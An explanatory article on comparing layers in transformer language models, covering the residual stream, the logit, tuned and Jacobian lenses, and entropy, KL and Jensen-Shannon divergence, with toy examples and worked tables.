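# Comparing layers inside a transformer: divergence patterns in the residual stream

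## Residual streams and the idea of comparing layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The prediction is computed from the last layer's output, but every layer's output has the same shape, so a researcher can measure how much the output of layer 12 of 48 differs from that of layer 13 or the final layer. Researchers make these comparisons to learn at what depth a prediction forms, whether later layers revise it, and which layers do similar work. The results are plotted as curves and heatmaps, and the main difficulty is interpreting them.

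### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, usually common words or pieces of rarer ones. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2. The model then keeps one vector for each position in the text, and every layer changes all of them.

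A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward block"). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds up information from their vectors in proportion to those weights. Without attention, a model could use only the current token to predict the next one. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

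Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(0) is the embedding, h(l) is the hidden state after l layers, and f stands for everything the next layer computes. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the usual modern design. Attention takes a normalised copy of h(l) and returns a vector a; the MLP takes a normalised copy of h(l) + a and returns a vector m; the new state is h(l) + a + m. The layer's update is therefore a + m, or h(l+1) − h(l). (Strictly, f also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, since attention draws on them.)

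Applying the equation at every layer in turn shows that the final state is the embedding plus all the updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

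The residual stream is a simple sum of the embeddings and sub-layer outputs only if the model does not normalise the stream itself. The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), gave the embeddings and every sub-layer's output 512 dimensions so that they could be added, but it normalised the result after each addition, which rescaled the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models instead normalise the input to each block, without rescaling the stream.

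### From the last hidden state to a prediction

The residual stream tends to grow in magnitude through the layers; Csordás and colleagues observed rapid growth in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. So before the model computes a prediction from the last hidden state, a final normalisation brings that state to a standard scale. LayerNorm, the older form, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Llama and many other models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square.

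The unembedding comes next. It is a matrix with one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the normalised state yields one score per token, the logits. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole procedure in one line:

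p = softmax(W · Norm(h(L)))

where L is the number of layers and W the unembedding. The normalisation is easy to forget when one applies the formula to a middle layer. Training fitted W to normalised vectors, which is why *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) applies the model's final normalisation at every layer before the matrix.

### What makes layers comparable

All the hidden states at a position have the same number of dimensions, so we can subtract one from another or measure the angle between them. Neither operation would be defined between layers of different widths. The unembedding matrix, which converts the last hidden state into token scores, can also be applied to earlier ones.

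The result may still be meaningless if the layers use different coordinates. The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding to a middle layer. *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post in which the pseudonymous nostalgebraist introduced it, describes an imaginary model that performs exactly GPT-2's computation but rotates the vector by an arbitrary amount at each layer. The rotations would lose no information, but applying the unembedding to any layer before the last would produce nonsense. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 is not like that. When a layer computes x + f(x), it can easily learn to leave the vector unchanged, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over one big one. These are only tendencies, so a model can still drift from the coordinates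 its unembedding uses, and the logit lens then gives poor readings.

Some of the resemblance between neighbouring layers comes from the additive form itself and would be there even if the updates were unrelated. The states after layers 30 and 31 share the embedding and thirty updates and differ by one, and the shared part grows with depth. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports a practical symptom of this. In a 28-layer model at the scale of Qwen3-0.6B, a learned mechanism for choosing among the running sums barely distinguished between them in the deep layers, but it distinguished far more sharply between the separate updates.

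Some of the newest models have given up the single running vector altogether. The developer DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), widens the stream to several parallel vectors, which make up the rows of a matrix X:

X(l+1) = B · X(l) + C · F(A · X(l))

A blends the vectors into one input for the layer F, C spreads the output back over them, and B mixes them with each other. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, instead uses Attention Residuals (Kimi, *Kimi K3*, 2026), which replace the fixed sum with learned weights over the earlier outputs (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). In both designs, the difference between successive states no longer isolates what one layer added, and for DeepSeek-V4 one must also decide which of the parallel vectors to compare. Peng, Rai and colleagues note in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability techniques tacitly assume a single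 stream. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, the models used in much of the literature, have a single stream.

### Comparing predictions and comparing vectors

One family of methods converts each hidden state into a probability distribution over tokens and compares the distributions, most often by KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The other family compares the hidden states directly as vectors, for instance by the angle between them.

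A toy example shows how a hidden state can change direction without changing the prediction. Suppose a model has only the tokens "cat", "dog" and "sun", and hidden states of three numbers. Its unembedding scores "cat" by the first number, "dog" by the second and "sun" by minus the sum of those two, and it ignores the third number. Without normalisation, if the state after some layer is (2, 1, 0), the scores are 2, 1 and −3, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.73 and "dog" 0.27. The next layer adds (−1, 2, 0), which makes the state (1, 3, 0), turns the vector by 45 degrees and raises the probability of "dog" to 0.88. The layer after that adds (0, 0, 6), which turns the vector by a further 62 degrees but leaves the prediction unchanged. With RMSNorm, the large third number would shrink the other two, and this last step would lower the probability of "dog" from 0.74 to 0.57, but "dog"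 would still be well ahead.

Real models have room for updates like the third layer's. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. The rest are available for material that one layer adds and another uses, including information about tokens elsewhere in the text. Comparing vectors detects this material, most of which is missed when comparing predictions, but it doesn't distinguish changes that matter to the output from those that don't.

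*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) measured how far apart both hidden states and predictions were in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. It compared two contexts of the same word at the same layer, rather than two different layers. The hidden states were furthest apart in the middle of the network and then partly converged, while the predictions kept diverging towards the top, so inferring either measurement from the other would have led to the wrong conclusion.

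### Four displays

Researchers plot the results in four main ways. One is the curve against the final layer, which shows the divergence between the prediction read at each layer and the model's actual output. The curve always ends at zero, because its last point compares the final layer with itself, so only its shape before that point is informative. For Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the divergence starts to fall around the middle of the network. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) plots the same curve for protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. In these models, the divergence often stays level or falls only slightly through much of the network, then declines clearly towards the end.

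A curve between adjacent layers instead shows how much each layer changes the state, measured for example by the length of the layer's update relative to the state it is added to, or by the angle between the two. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative length stays fairly high through the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few. Csordás and colleagues measured this on ten problems from one set of school mathematics questions, a small sample for a general claim, but *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) has since reported curves of this kind for models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia families.

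An all-pairs map compares every layer with every other layer instead of with a single reference. It is a square grid with the layers along both sides. Each cell holds the similarity or divergence between two layers, so a run of similar layers appears as a block on the diagonal. Peng and colleagues made one for a 781-million-parameter model with parallel streams, which they concatenated for the comparison. They saw two regions of high similarity, one in the early layers and one from the middle onwards.

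Last, the token-by-layer heatmap shows a single passage instead of an average, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. According to *PatchLens* (2026), each cell conventionally contains the most probable token at that point and is coloured by one number, which may be the token's probability, its rank or the entropy (the spread) of the whole distribution. This is the easiest display to understand, but it is also easy to read too much into, more so than the others, because a striking example may not be typical.

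### How the reference layer shapes the story

The subject also began with the heatmap. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, printed the top guess at every other layer, and found that the middle layers' guesses were intelligible. Further plots coloured each cell by the KL divergence between that layer's prediction and the final one, and added the input embeddings as the bottom row.

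The input row was very different from every row above it. Its values were so far above 30 that nostalgebraist capped the colour scale there to keep the other differences visible. After one layer, the readout already looked more like the output, 47 layers later, than like the input, and it then approached the output smoothly. The natural conclusion was that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine a prediction.

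Commenters on the post asked about comparing every layer with the input instead. These comparisons again showed an abrupt change in the lowest layers followed by slower change, but the jump was much smaller, and no cell reached 30. The input also remained partly visible in later layers, where its token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000. One rare word, "plasma", which appears again later in the text, was preserved unusually well. In an addendum, nostalgebraist conceded that describing the process as a sudden jump followed by smooth change had been misleading, because KL divergence is not a distance and its values do not measure lengths along a path.

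The bottom row itself is part of the explanation. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to unembed them, so a readout of the input gives nearly all the probability to the input token, which is seldom the right next token. This distribution scores extremely badly against the final prediction. The row would look different in a model with separate matrices. Elhage and colleagues argue that the direct path from embedding to unembedding comes to represent which token commonly follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which traced five models layer by layer on yes-or-no questions, recommends treating the embedding layer as a baseline that varies with the tokenizer, not as a prediction about the question.

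So the same forward pass of one model supported two accounts, one in which the early layers discard the input and another in which they keep a fair amount of it. Neither plot contained an error. Comparing adjacent layers would have given a third account, but a limited one, because a series of small changes can add up to a large change or cancel out.

### What researchers ask of the comparison

The most common question is when a prediction forms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the token C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and climb to first place by the final layer. One could say the prediction forms at layer 6, at the final layer, or somewhere between, and the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. The 2020 post reported that GPT-2 often came close to its final distribution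 long before the last layer. In all five models of *Surrogate Fidelity*, the median divergence over 500 questions fell below 0.1 nats (a unit of divergence) only in the last one to three layers. The models and texts differ, but so do the standards, since having the right token among the leading candidates is a much weaker requirement than having the whole distribution nearly right.

Comparing layers can also show whether the model's top prediction changes along the way. In the GPT-2 heatmaps, the predicted continuation of "an aut" was first "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". For "model with 175", the prediction was first "million" and finally a comma, although the correct word was "billion". An average over many tokens can hide such changes. An early top-ranked token also doesn't show that the model has settled on a prediction. *PatchLens* warns that later layers may overwrite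 a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

The adjacent-layer curve and the all-pairs map can also help identify layers that do similar work. This is useful because a layer that merely repeats its neighbour is a candidate for removal. But layers that resemble each other aren't necessarily interchangeable. When Peng and colleagues silenced pairs of parallel streams and then restored one of the two, some streams that looked much alike made up for the loss to clearly different degrees. They tested streams within a layer, but the same doubt applies to two layers that share a bright block on the map.

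## Turning a middle layer's state into a prediction

A readout turns a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, into probabilities for tokens. Any curve of predictions across layers therefore depends on the readout as well as the model. The simplest readout, the logit lens, reuses the model's last steps. The tuned lens of 2023 applies a learned correction before those steps, and the Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, uses a correction calculated from the model's derivatives.

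### The logit lens, step by step

Take the hidden state h(l) at the chosen layer and token position, apply the model's final normalisation with its learned weights, multiply by the unembedding W, and finish with softmax:

q(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l)))

The model's actual prediction has nearly the same form, because the last hidden state is h(l) plus all the updates still to come. Writing u(k) for the update of layer k, it is

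p = softmax(W · Norm(h(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(L)))

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The method needs no training, but implementations vary. For example, the plots in *interpreting GPT* used states taken after the normalisation but before its learned rescaling.

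Skipping the normalisation altogether distorts the prediction more. In the toy model from the previous section, the first number of the state favours "cat", the second favours "dog" and the third has no effect. An early state of (0.2, 0.1, 0) gives nearly flat probabilities of 0.40 for "cat", 0.36 for "dog" and 0.24 for "sun". The earlier state (2, 1, 0) points in the same direction but is ten times as long, and it gave "cat" 0.73 and "dog" 0.27. Real hidden states tend to grow through the layers, so unnormalised predictions sharpen with depth even where no layer has changed the relative standing of the tokens. A plot of their divergence from the final layer would then show a smooth convergence caused by the growth in length.

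With RMSNorm, both toy states give the same reading of 0.67, 0.31 and 0.01, but that reading no longer reflects the state's length. A short early state can therefore produce a confident prediction that the next few updates, which may be much longer, easily overturn.

### Why middle layers can look like noise

Suppose a middle layer of the toy model stores its choice of "dog" in the third number, so that the state is (0, 0, 6), and a later layer moves the 6 into the second place, giving (0, 6, 0). The logit lens gives each token a probability of one third at the middle layer, and gives "dog" 0.83 after the move. The middle state already held everything needed to produce the answer, but in a place the unembedding doesn't use, so the divergence curve would make the decision look late. A large divergence can therefore come from either an undecided state or a differently encoded answer, and the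 logit lens alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Several real models behave like this. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. A divergence curve for those layers would mostly compare a copy of the input token with a prediction of the next one.

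One cause is the assumption that the missing updates are zero. Later layers may add much the same vector on every text, and a model can come to rely on that average as a constant. Leaving it out shifts every reading in the same direction. Belrose and colleagues measured this shift, which they call the bias of the lens, as the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the final predictions, each averaged over all positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits.

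The bias sets a lower bound on the logit-lens curve. KL divergence is jointly convex, so the average divergence over individual tokens is at least as large as the divergence between the average distributions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the curve therefore cannot fall below 4 or 5 bits, however much information the hidden states contain about the next token.

A second cause is that the coordinates drift from layer to layer. Hidden states often have a few "rogue dimensions", entries that vary far more than the rest, which appear at only some layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate every comparison of the layers' covariances. After removing those two, Belrose and colleagues still found that layers were steadily less alike the further apart they were. The final layer often differed sharply even from the layers just before it. That last change matters most for the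 logit lens because training fitted the unembedding to the final layer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to translate each layer's state into the final layer's coordinates before reading it:

tuned(l) = softmax(W · Norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

A(l) is a square matrix and b(l) a constant vector, both learned separately for each layer. The vector adds the average update that the logit lens omits, and the matrix corrects for changes of coordinates. In the toy model, a matrix that swaps the second and third numbers turns (0, 0, 6) into (0, 6, 0), and the middle layer's prediction becomes "dog" with probability 0.83.

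Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the average, over a large sample of text, of

KL(p ‖ tuned(l))

where p is the model's final prediction for the same token. Each map starts as the identity, which makes it the plain logit lens, and then takes 250 training steps on 262,144 tokens each. With 1,600 dimensions, as in the largest GPT-2, the matrix has 2.56 million entries. A new unembedding for every layer, the obvious alternative, would need about 80 million entries per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that it trained more slowly and often ended up with worse predictions.

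The tuned lens had much lower perplexity and bias than the logit lens across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability assigned to the true next token, so lower is better.) A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss, which is consistent with gradual drift. Maps also transferred to fine-tuned models. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with an increase in loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. A researcher can therefore use the same lenses to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version.

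*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) compares the raw logit lens with a learned linear lens on transformers built from units whose values lie between 0 and 1, so that a person can interpret each unit as a feature being present or absent. Even in these models, the raw logit lens decoded the middle layers with an accuracy of only about 0.05 to 0.08. The learned lens raised accuracy to between 0.30 and 0.36, which is still well short of a complete reading. These results come from 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, each trained once.

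Oskin also traces the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". With the raw lens, words related to the answer appear only in layers 9 to 11. With the learned lens, "worst" ranks fifth in one layer-3 update, behind "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration", and a layer-5 update decodes to "opposite". Oskin estimates that signs of the answer appear about six layers earlier with the learned lens. However, the raw readings all come from the last position in the prompt, while the learned ones come from whichever position was most relevant to the task, and this choice may account for some of the six layers. Under either lens, "worst" reaches first place only in the last few layers.

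### Can the learned map supply the agreement?

Researchers train a tuned lens to match the model's final prediction, then use it to measure how far each layer's prediction is from that final one. Its divergence curve should therefore be lower than the logit lens's. A lower curve leaves open how much of the agreement was already in the hidden state.

Consider a layer that contains no information about the text at all. Training could set A(l) to zero and choose b(l) so that the lens always outputs something close to the model's average prediction, with common words such as "the" near the top. For any constant prediction q, the average divergence from the final layer splits exactly into two parts:

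average of KL(p ‖ q) = average of KL(p ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

Here p̄ is the average final prediction. The second part is the bias, which training b(l) can largely remove without using the hidden state. The first part remains for a lens that ignores the text, so a tuned-lens curve is informative only where it falls below that level.

Belrose and colleagues first defend the lens by noting that it is trained to match the model's own predictions, not the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model lacks. This answers one worry well, but a lens can still use information that the state contains and later layers don't use. Suppose the third number in the toy model records only that the passage is about pets, and the later layers work out "dog" from something else. If "dog" usually follows in such passages, the trained lens will predict it early from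 the third number, even though the model doesn't use that number in its own calculation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same warning about trained probes in general.

Their second defence is experimental. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that mattered most to the tuned lens, replaced the state's component along each one with its average value, and measured how much the lens's output changed. They then made the same replacements inside the running model and measured the change in its output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. In another test, on Pythia 160M, they swapped in the ten most influential components from a different text. The lens's and the model's predictions tended to shift in similar directions, more so at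 later layers. The match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout.

These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on irrelevant features, but they don't show that the model has reached its answer at the layer where the lens finds it. The map replaces all the remaining layers and can do part of their computation in one step. A close match at layer 10 therefore shows only that a linear map can recover most of the prediction from that layer. The map's contribution is limited because it applies the same matrix to every text, and it can't supply information that later attention brings in because it has no access to other positions. A more flexible map can do more of the computation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement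 a chosen computation. It recommends comparing any probe with one trained on random representations, and the same control suits a tuned lens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, calculate the correction from the model instead of training it to match the output. If one changes a single number in h(l) very slightly, the change spreads through the later layers and alters the final hidden state, both at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a final number. Gurnee and colleagues compute it by backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies derivatives during training, and average it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a source position t and a target position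 t′ that is the same or later:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The reading is then

jacobian(l) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) · h(l)))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens. In the toy model, a later layer moves the third number into the second position, and its Jacobian does the same. Applying the Jacobian therefore turns (0, 0, 6) into (0, 6, 0), and "dog" appears at the middle layer without any fitting. This result is exact because the toy model is linear. In a real model, the averaged matrix is only a first-order approximation to what the later layers do on a typical text.

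Because the residual stream is additive, the Jacobian at the token's own position is the identity plus a term for everything the later layers do with the state. The logit lens keeps only the identity. At later positions the Jacobian has no identity term, since the state can affect them only through attention. The Jacobian lens includes those positions, so it finds tokens that the state makes more likely further on in the text, as well as candidates for the next token.

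A divergence curve can therefore drop abruptly even when the next token was never in doubt. In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been told to "introspect deeply" while counting to five. The lens yields words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" in the middle layers, and the next token of the count only in the last few. The divergence from the final prediction would be large through the middle layers and then fall because the lens picks up a different kind of content.

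The same property is an advantage for finding intermediate steps. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares two lenses on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first from layers 22 to 24, and shows "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. According to *J-Space*, the Anthropic paper found that the tuned lens can skip intermediate steps that the model doesn't output. This fits the tuned lens's training, which rewards predicting the eventual output, and "spider" isn't part of that output. The article also describes an intervention in which replacing "spider" with "ant" along the Jacobian lens's directions changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, so the representation the lens found affected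 the answer in that case.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the method's readings from roughly the first third of the model as noisy and largely uninterpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the useful layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth. Like the other lenses, the method names only single tokens, so a concept that the tokenizer splits into pieces may be hard to recognise.

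### How well the Jacobian lens travels

In an informal replication on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens generally performed worse than the logit lens. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all eleven layers before the last. Its median ranks in the early layers were in the thousands, while the logit lens's were 43 or better. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens ranked the prediction higher at only one of 23 layers, by a single place. It also did worse on tokens further ahead, where its design should have helped. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was the identity, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the results.

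Two artefacts from this work apply to any readout. The first comes from the final step of both lenses, which adds a fixed score to each token. In GPT-2, that score had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so a lens can get fairly good ranks by favouring common tokens. The second appeared when the replication kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries. The lens then seemed to beat the logit lens at seven of the eleven layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. This problem was immediately clear from the top tokens, but would not have been visible from the ranks alone.

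The replication computed its Jacobians from at most 150 sequences, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original, and it used small models from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. Its results are a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens is always better, but they are weak evidence about large models.

A much larger model gave the opposite result. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a small adapter between them. They asked whether the language model needed many layers to work out that an image patch showed a dog, or whether that information was already present when the patch entered the model. The logit lens suggested a gradual process, with "dog" emerging only in the middle layers.

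They then controlled for the possibility that the model simply favours the word "dog". Using six photographs of dogs and six of cats, they counted how often "dog" scored higher than "cat" on dog patches and subtracted how often it did so on cat patches. By this measure, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The logit lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50 of 78, and until about layer 45 it tended to score "dog" higher even on cat patches.

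Lee and colleagues have two more pieces of evidence that the early signal is real. A simple linear classifier applied to the adapter's output already scored 0.96 at separating object from background, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and all the model's layers together raised that score by at most 0.03. When they added the lens's "cat" direction to the patches of a dog image, the score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 trials, whereas three control directions of the same size changed the result in at most one.

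None of this carried over to the smaller Qwen3 models they tested, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In those models the Jacobian lens discriminated only weakly, and the logit lens did better in the late layers. Because the models differ in family and training as well as size, Lee and colleagues do not attribute the difference to scale. Their test also compares only two words at a time. A lens can correctly rank "dog" above "cat" and still give a poor distribution over the whole vocabulary, which a divergence curve depends on.

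### Choosing a readout

The choice should follow from the claim one wants to make:

- To measure how close a layer is to the output in the output's own coordinates, use the logit lens. It needs no fitting and is most reliable in the late layers. In earlier ones, a high divergence is not evidence of indecision.
- To ask how much of the final prediction a layer already makes available, use a tuned lens on text that played no part in its training, and plot the constant-prediction level beside the curve.
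- To look for intermediate concepts, use the Jacobian lens in the middle layers and confirm the important ones by intervention. Its distance from the final prediction is a poor measure of progress towards an answer.

The map's shape can depend on the readout, so it is worth repeating the map with a second one before interpreting it. For Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues correlated how late in training the model learned each example with the depth at which its top answer stopped changing. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, examples learned later appeared to settle earlier in the network with the logit lens (a correlation of −0.34) but later with the tuned lens (0.59).

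If a sharp fall in divergence appears at the same layer under both the logit lens and the tuned lens, a change of coordinates is an unlikely cause. If it appears only under the logit lens, and the tuned-lens curve was already low, a change of coordinates is the better explanation. A fall that appears only under the tuned lens is a reason to check that lens's fit, preferably on a fresh sample of text. Agreement between the two lenses is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the final normalisation and the unembedding, and a preference for common tokens in that last step will affect them both.

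## Measuring how far apart two predictions are

A readout gives one probability distribution per layer. To draw a curve or a map, a researcher then has to reduce each pair of distributions to a single number, and the usual measures do this differently. Suppose a four-layer model gives these readings at one position, for the same three tokens as in the earlier toy model:

| Layer | cat | dog | sun |
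|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 (final) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

"Cat" leads narrowly at layer 1, falls behind "dog" at layer 2, recovers at layer 3 and is far ahead in the last row. Below, p1 to p4 stand for the four rows.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) · log p(x)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. That maximum is 1.10 nats for three tokens and 10.8 nats for GPT-2's 50,257.

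In the example, entropy falls steadily from 1.08 to 0.95, 0.80 and 0.38 nats, even though the most likely token changes twice. Swapping the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" at layer 2 would leave its entropy unchanged. *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to using entropy to pick out important tokens during reinforcement learning, and compares whole distributions instead. An entropy curve shows whether predictions are becoming more concentrated, but not whether they are getting closer to the final prediction.

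### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence compares two distributions:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

One way to understand it is through surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability one had given to the token that occurs. If tokens occur with layer 4's probabilities, someone who knows those probabilities has an average surprise of 0.38 nats, which is layer 4's entropy. Someone who expects layer 1's probabilities has an average surprise of 0.94. The difference, 0.56 nats, is KL(p4 ‖ p1). For layer 2 the calculation is

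0.90 · ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.08 · ln(0.08/0.60) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.20) = 1.35 − 0.16 − 0.05 ≈ 1.15

and for layer 3 the result is 0.12. The curve against the final layer therefore rises from 0.56 to 1.15 at layer 2, where "dog" takes the lead, before falling to 0.12 and then zero.

KL is never negative, has no upper limit, and is zero only if the distributions are equal. *Strengthened second law for periodic processes* (2026) notes in its mathematical background that KL is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

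KL divergence is asymmetric because the first distribution weights every term. With the final layer first, the divergence is large when an earlier layer gives little probability to a token that is likely under the final layer. With the order reversed, it is large when the earlier layer gives substantial probability to tokens that are unlikely under the final layer. The reversed values, KL(p1 ‖ p4), KL(p2 ‖ p4) and KL(p3 ‖ p4), are 0.82, 1.37 and 0.17 nats. All three are higher than before because the earlier layers give "dog" and "sun" far more probability than layer 4 does.

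The two directions can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose an overconfident layer has the reading (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). With the final layer first, its KL is 0.32 nats and layer 3's is 0.12, so the overconfident layer looks further from the output. With the final layer second, its KL is 0.10 and layer 3's is 0.17, so it looks closer. The 0.32 comes mainly from "dog", to which the overconfident layer gives 0.1% and the final layer gives 8%. A plot labelled only "KL to the final layer" could show either direction.

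The triangle inequality is the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. KL breaks this rule in our example. The direct value KL(p4 ‖ p2) is 1.15, but the detour through p3, KL(p4 ‖ p3) + KL(p3 ‖ p2), is only 0.71. This is why nostalgebraist concedes that KL values don't measure lengths along a path.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

JS divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

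JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Swapping p and q doesn't change JS. Because m gives each token at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, the ratio inside each logarithm can't exceed 2, so JS can't exceed log 2, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit. It reaches that limit when no token has nonzero probability under both distributions.

The average of the predictions at layers 2 and 4 is (0.55, 0.34, 0.11), and their JS divergence is 0.276 nats, or 0.40 bits, which is 40% of the maximum. The JS divergence from layer 4 is 0.153 nats for layer 1 and 0.034 nats for layer 3.

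The limit makes JS easier to average and to compare between models, but it also makes very poor predictions hard to tell apart. Suppose the final layer gives "cat" a probability of 1, and an earlier layer gives "cat" one chance in a thousand and "dog" the rest. JS is then 0.994 bits. If a still earlier layer gave "cat" one chance in a billion, JS would rise only to 1.000, while the KL from the final layer would triple from 6.9 to 20.7 nats. A JS curve can therefore look flat across early layers even when their predictions are improving considerably.

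JS doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality either, but its square root does. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that the square root is a metric, meaning it has all the formal properties of a distance. In the example, the JS divergence between layers 2 and 4 is 0.276, which is more than the total of the two steps through layer 3 (0.134 + 0.034 = 0.168). With square roots, the value between layers 2 and 4 is 0.525, and the two steps through layer 3 add up to 0.551, so the inequality holds.

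This matters most for an all-pairs map, because some methods for grouping layers or plotting them as points in a plane assume that the map's entries behave like distances, and raw JS values may not. A curve that compares each layer with one reference layer doesn't need this property. Taking the square root would change the curve's shape but not the order of the layers.

### Where the measures disagree

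The full results for the example, in nats, are:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| KL, final layer first | 0.56 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 0 |
| KL, final layer second | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.17 | 0 |
| JS with the final layer | 0.153 | 0.276 | 0.034 | 0 |
| JS with the previous layer | – | 0.035 | 0.134 | 0.034 |
| Same top token as the final layer | yes | no | yes | yes |

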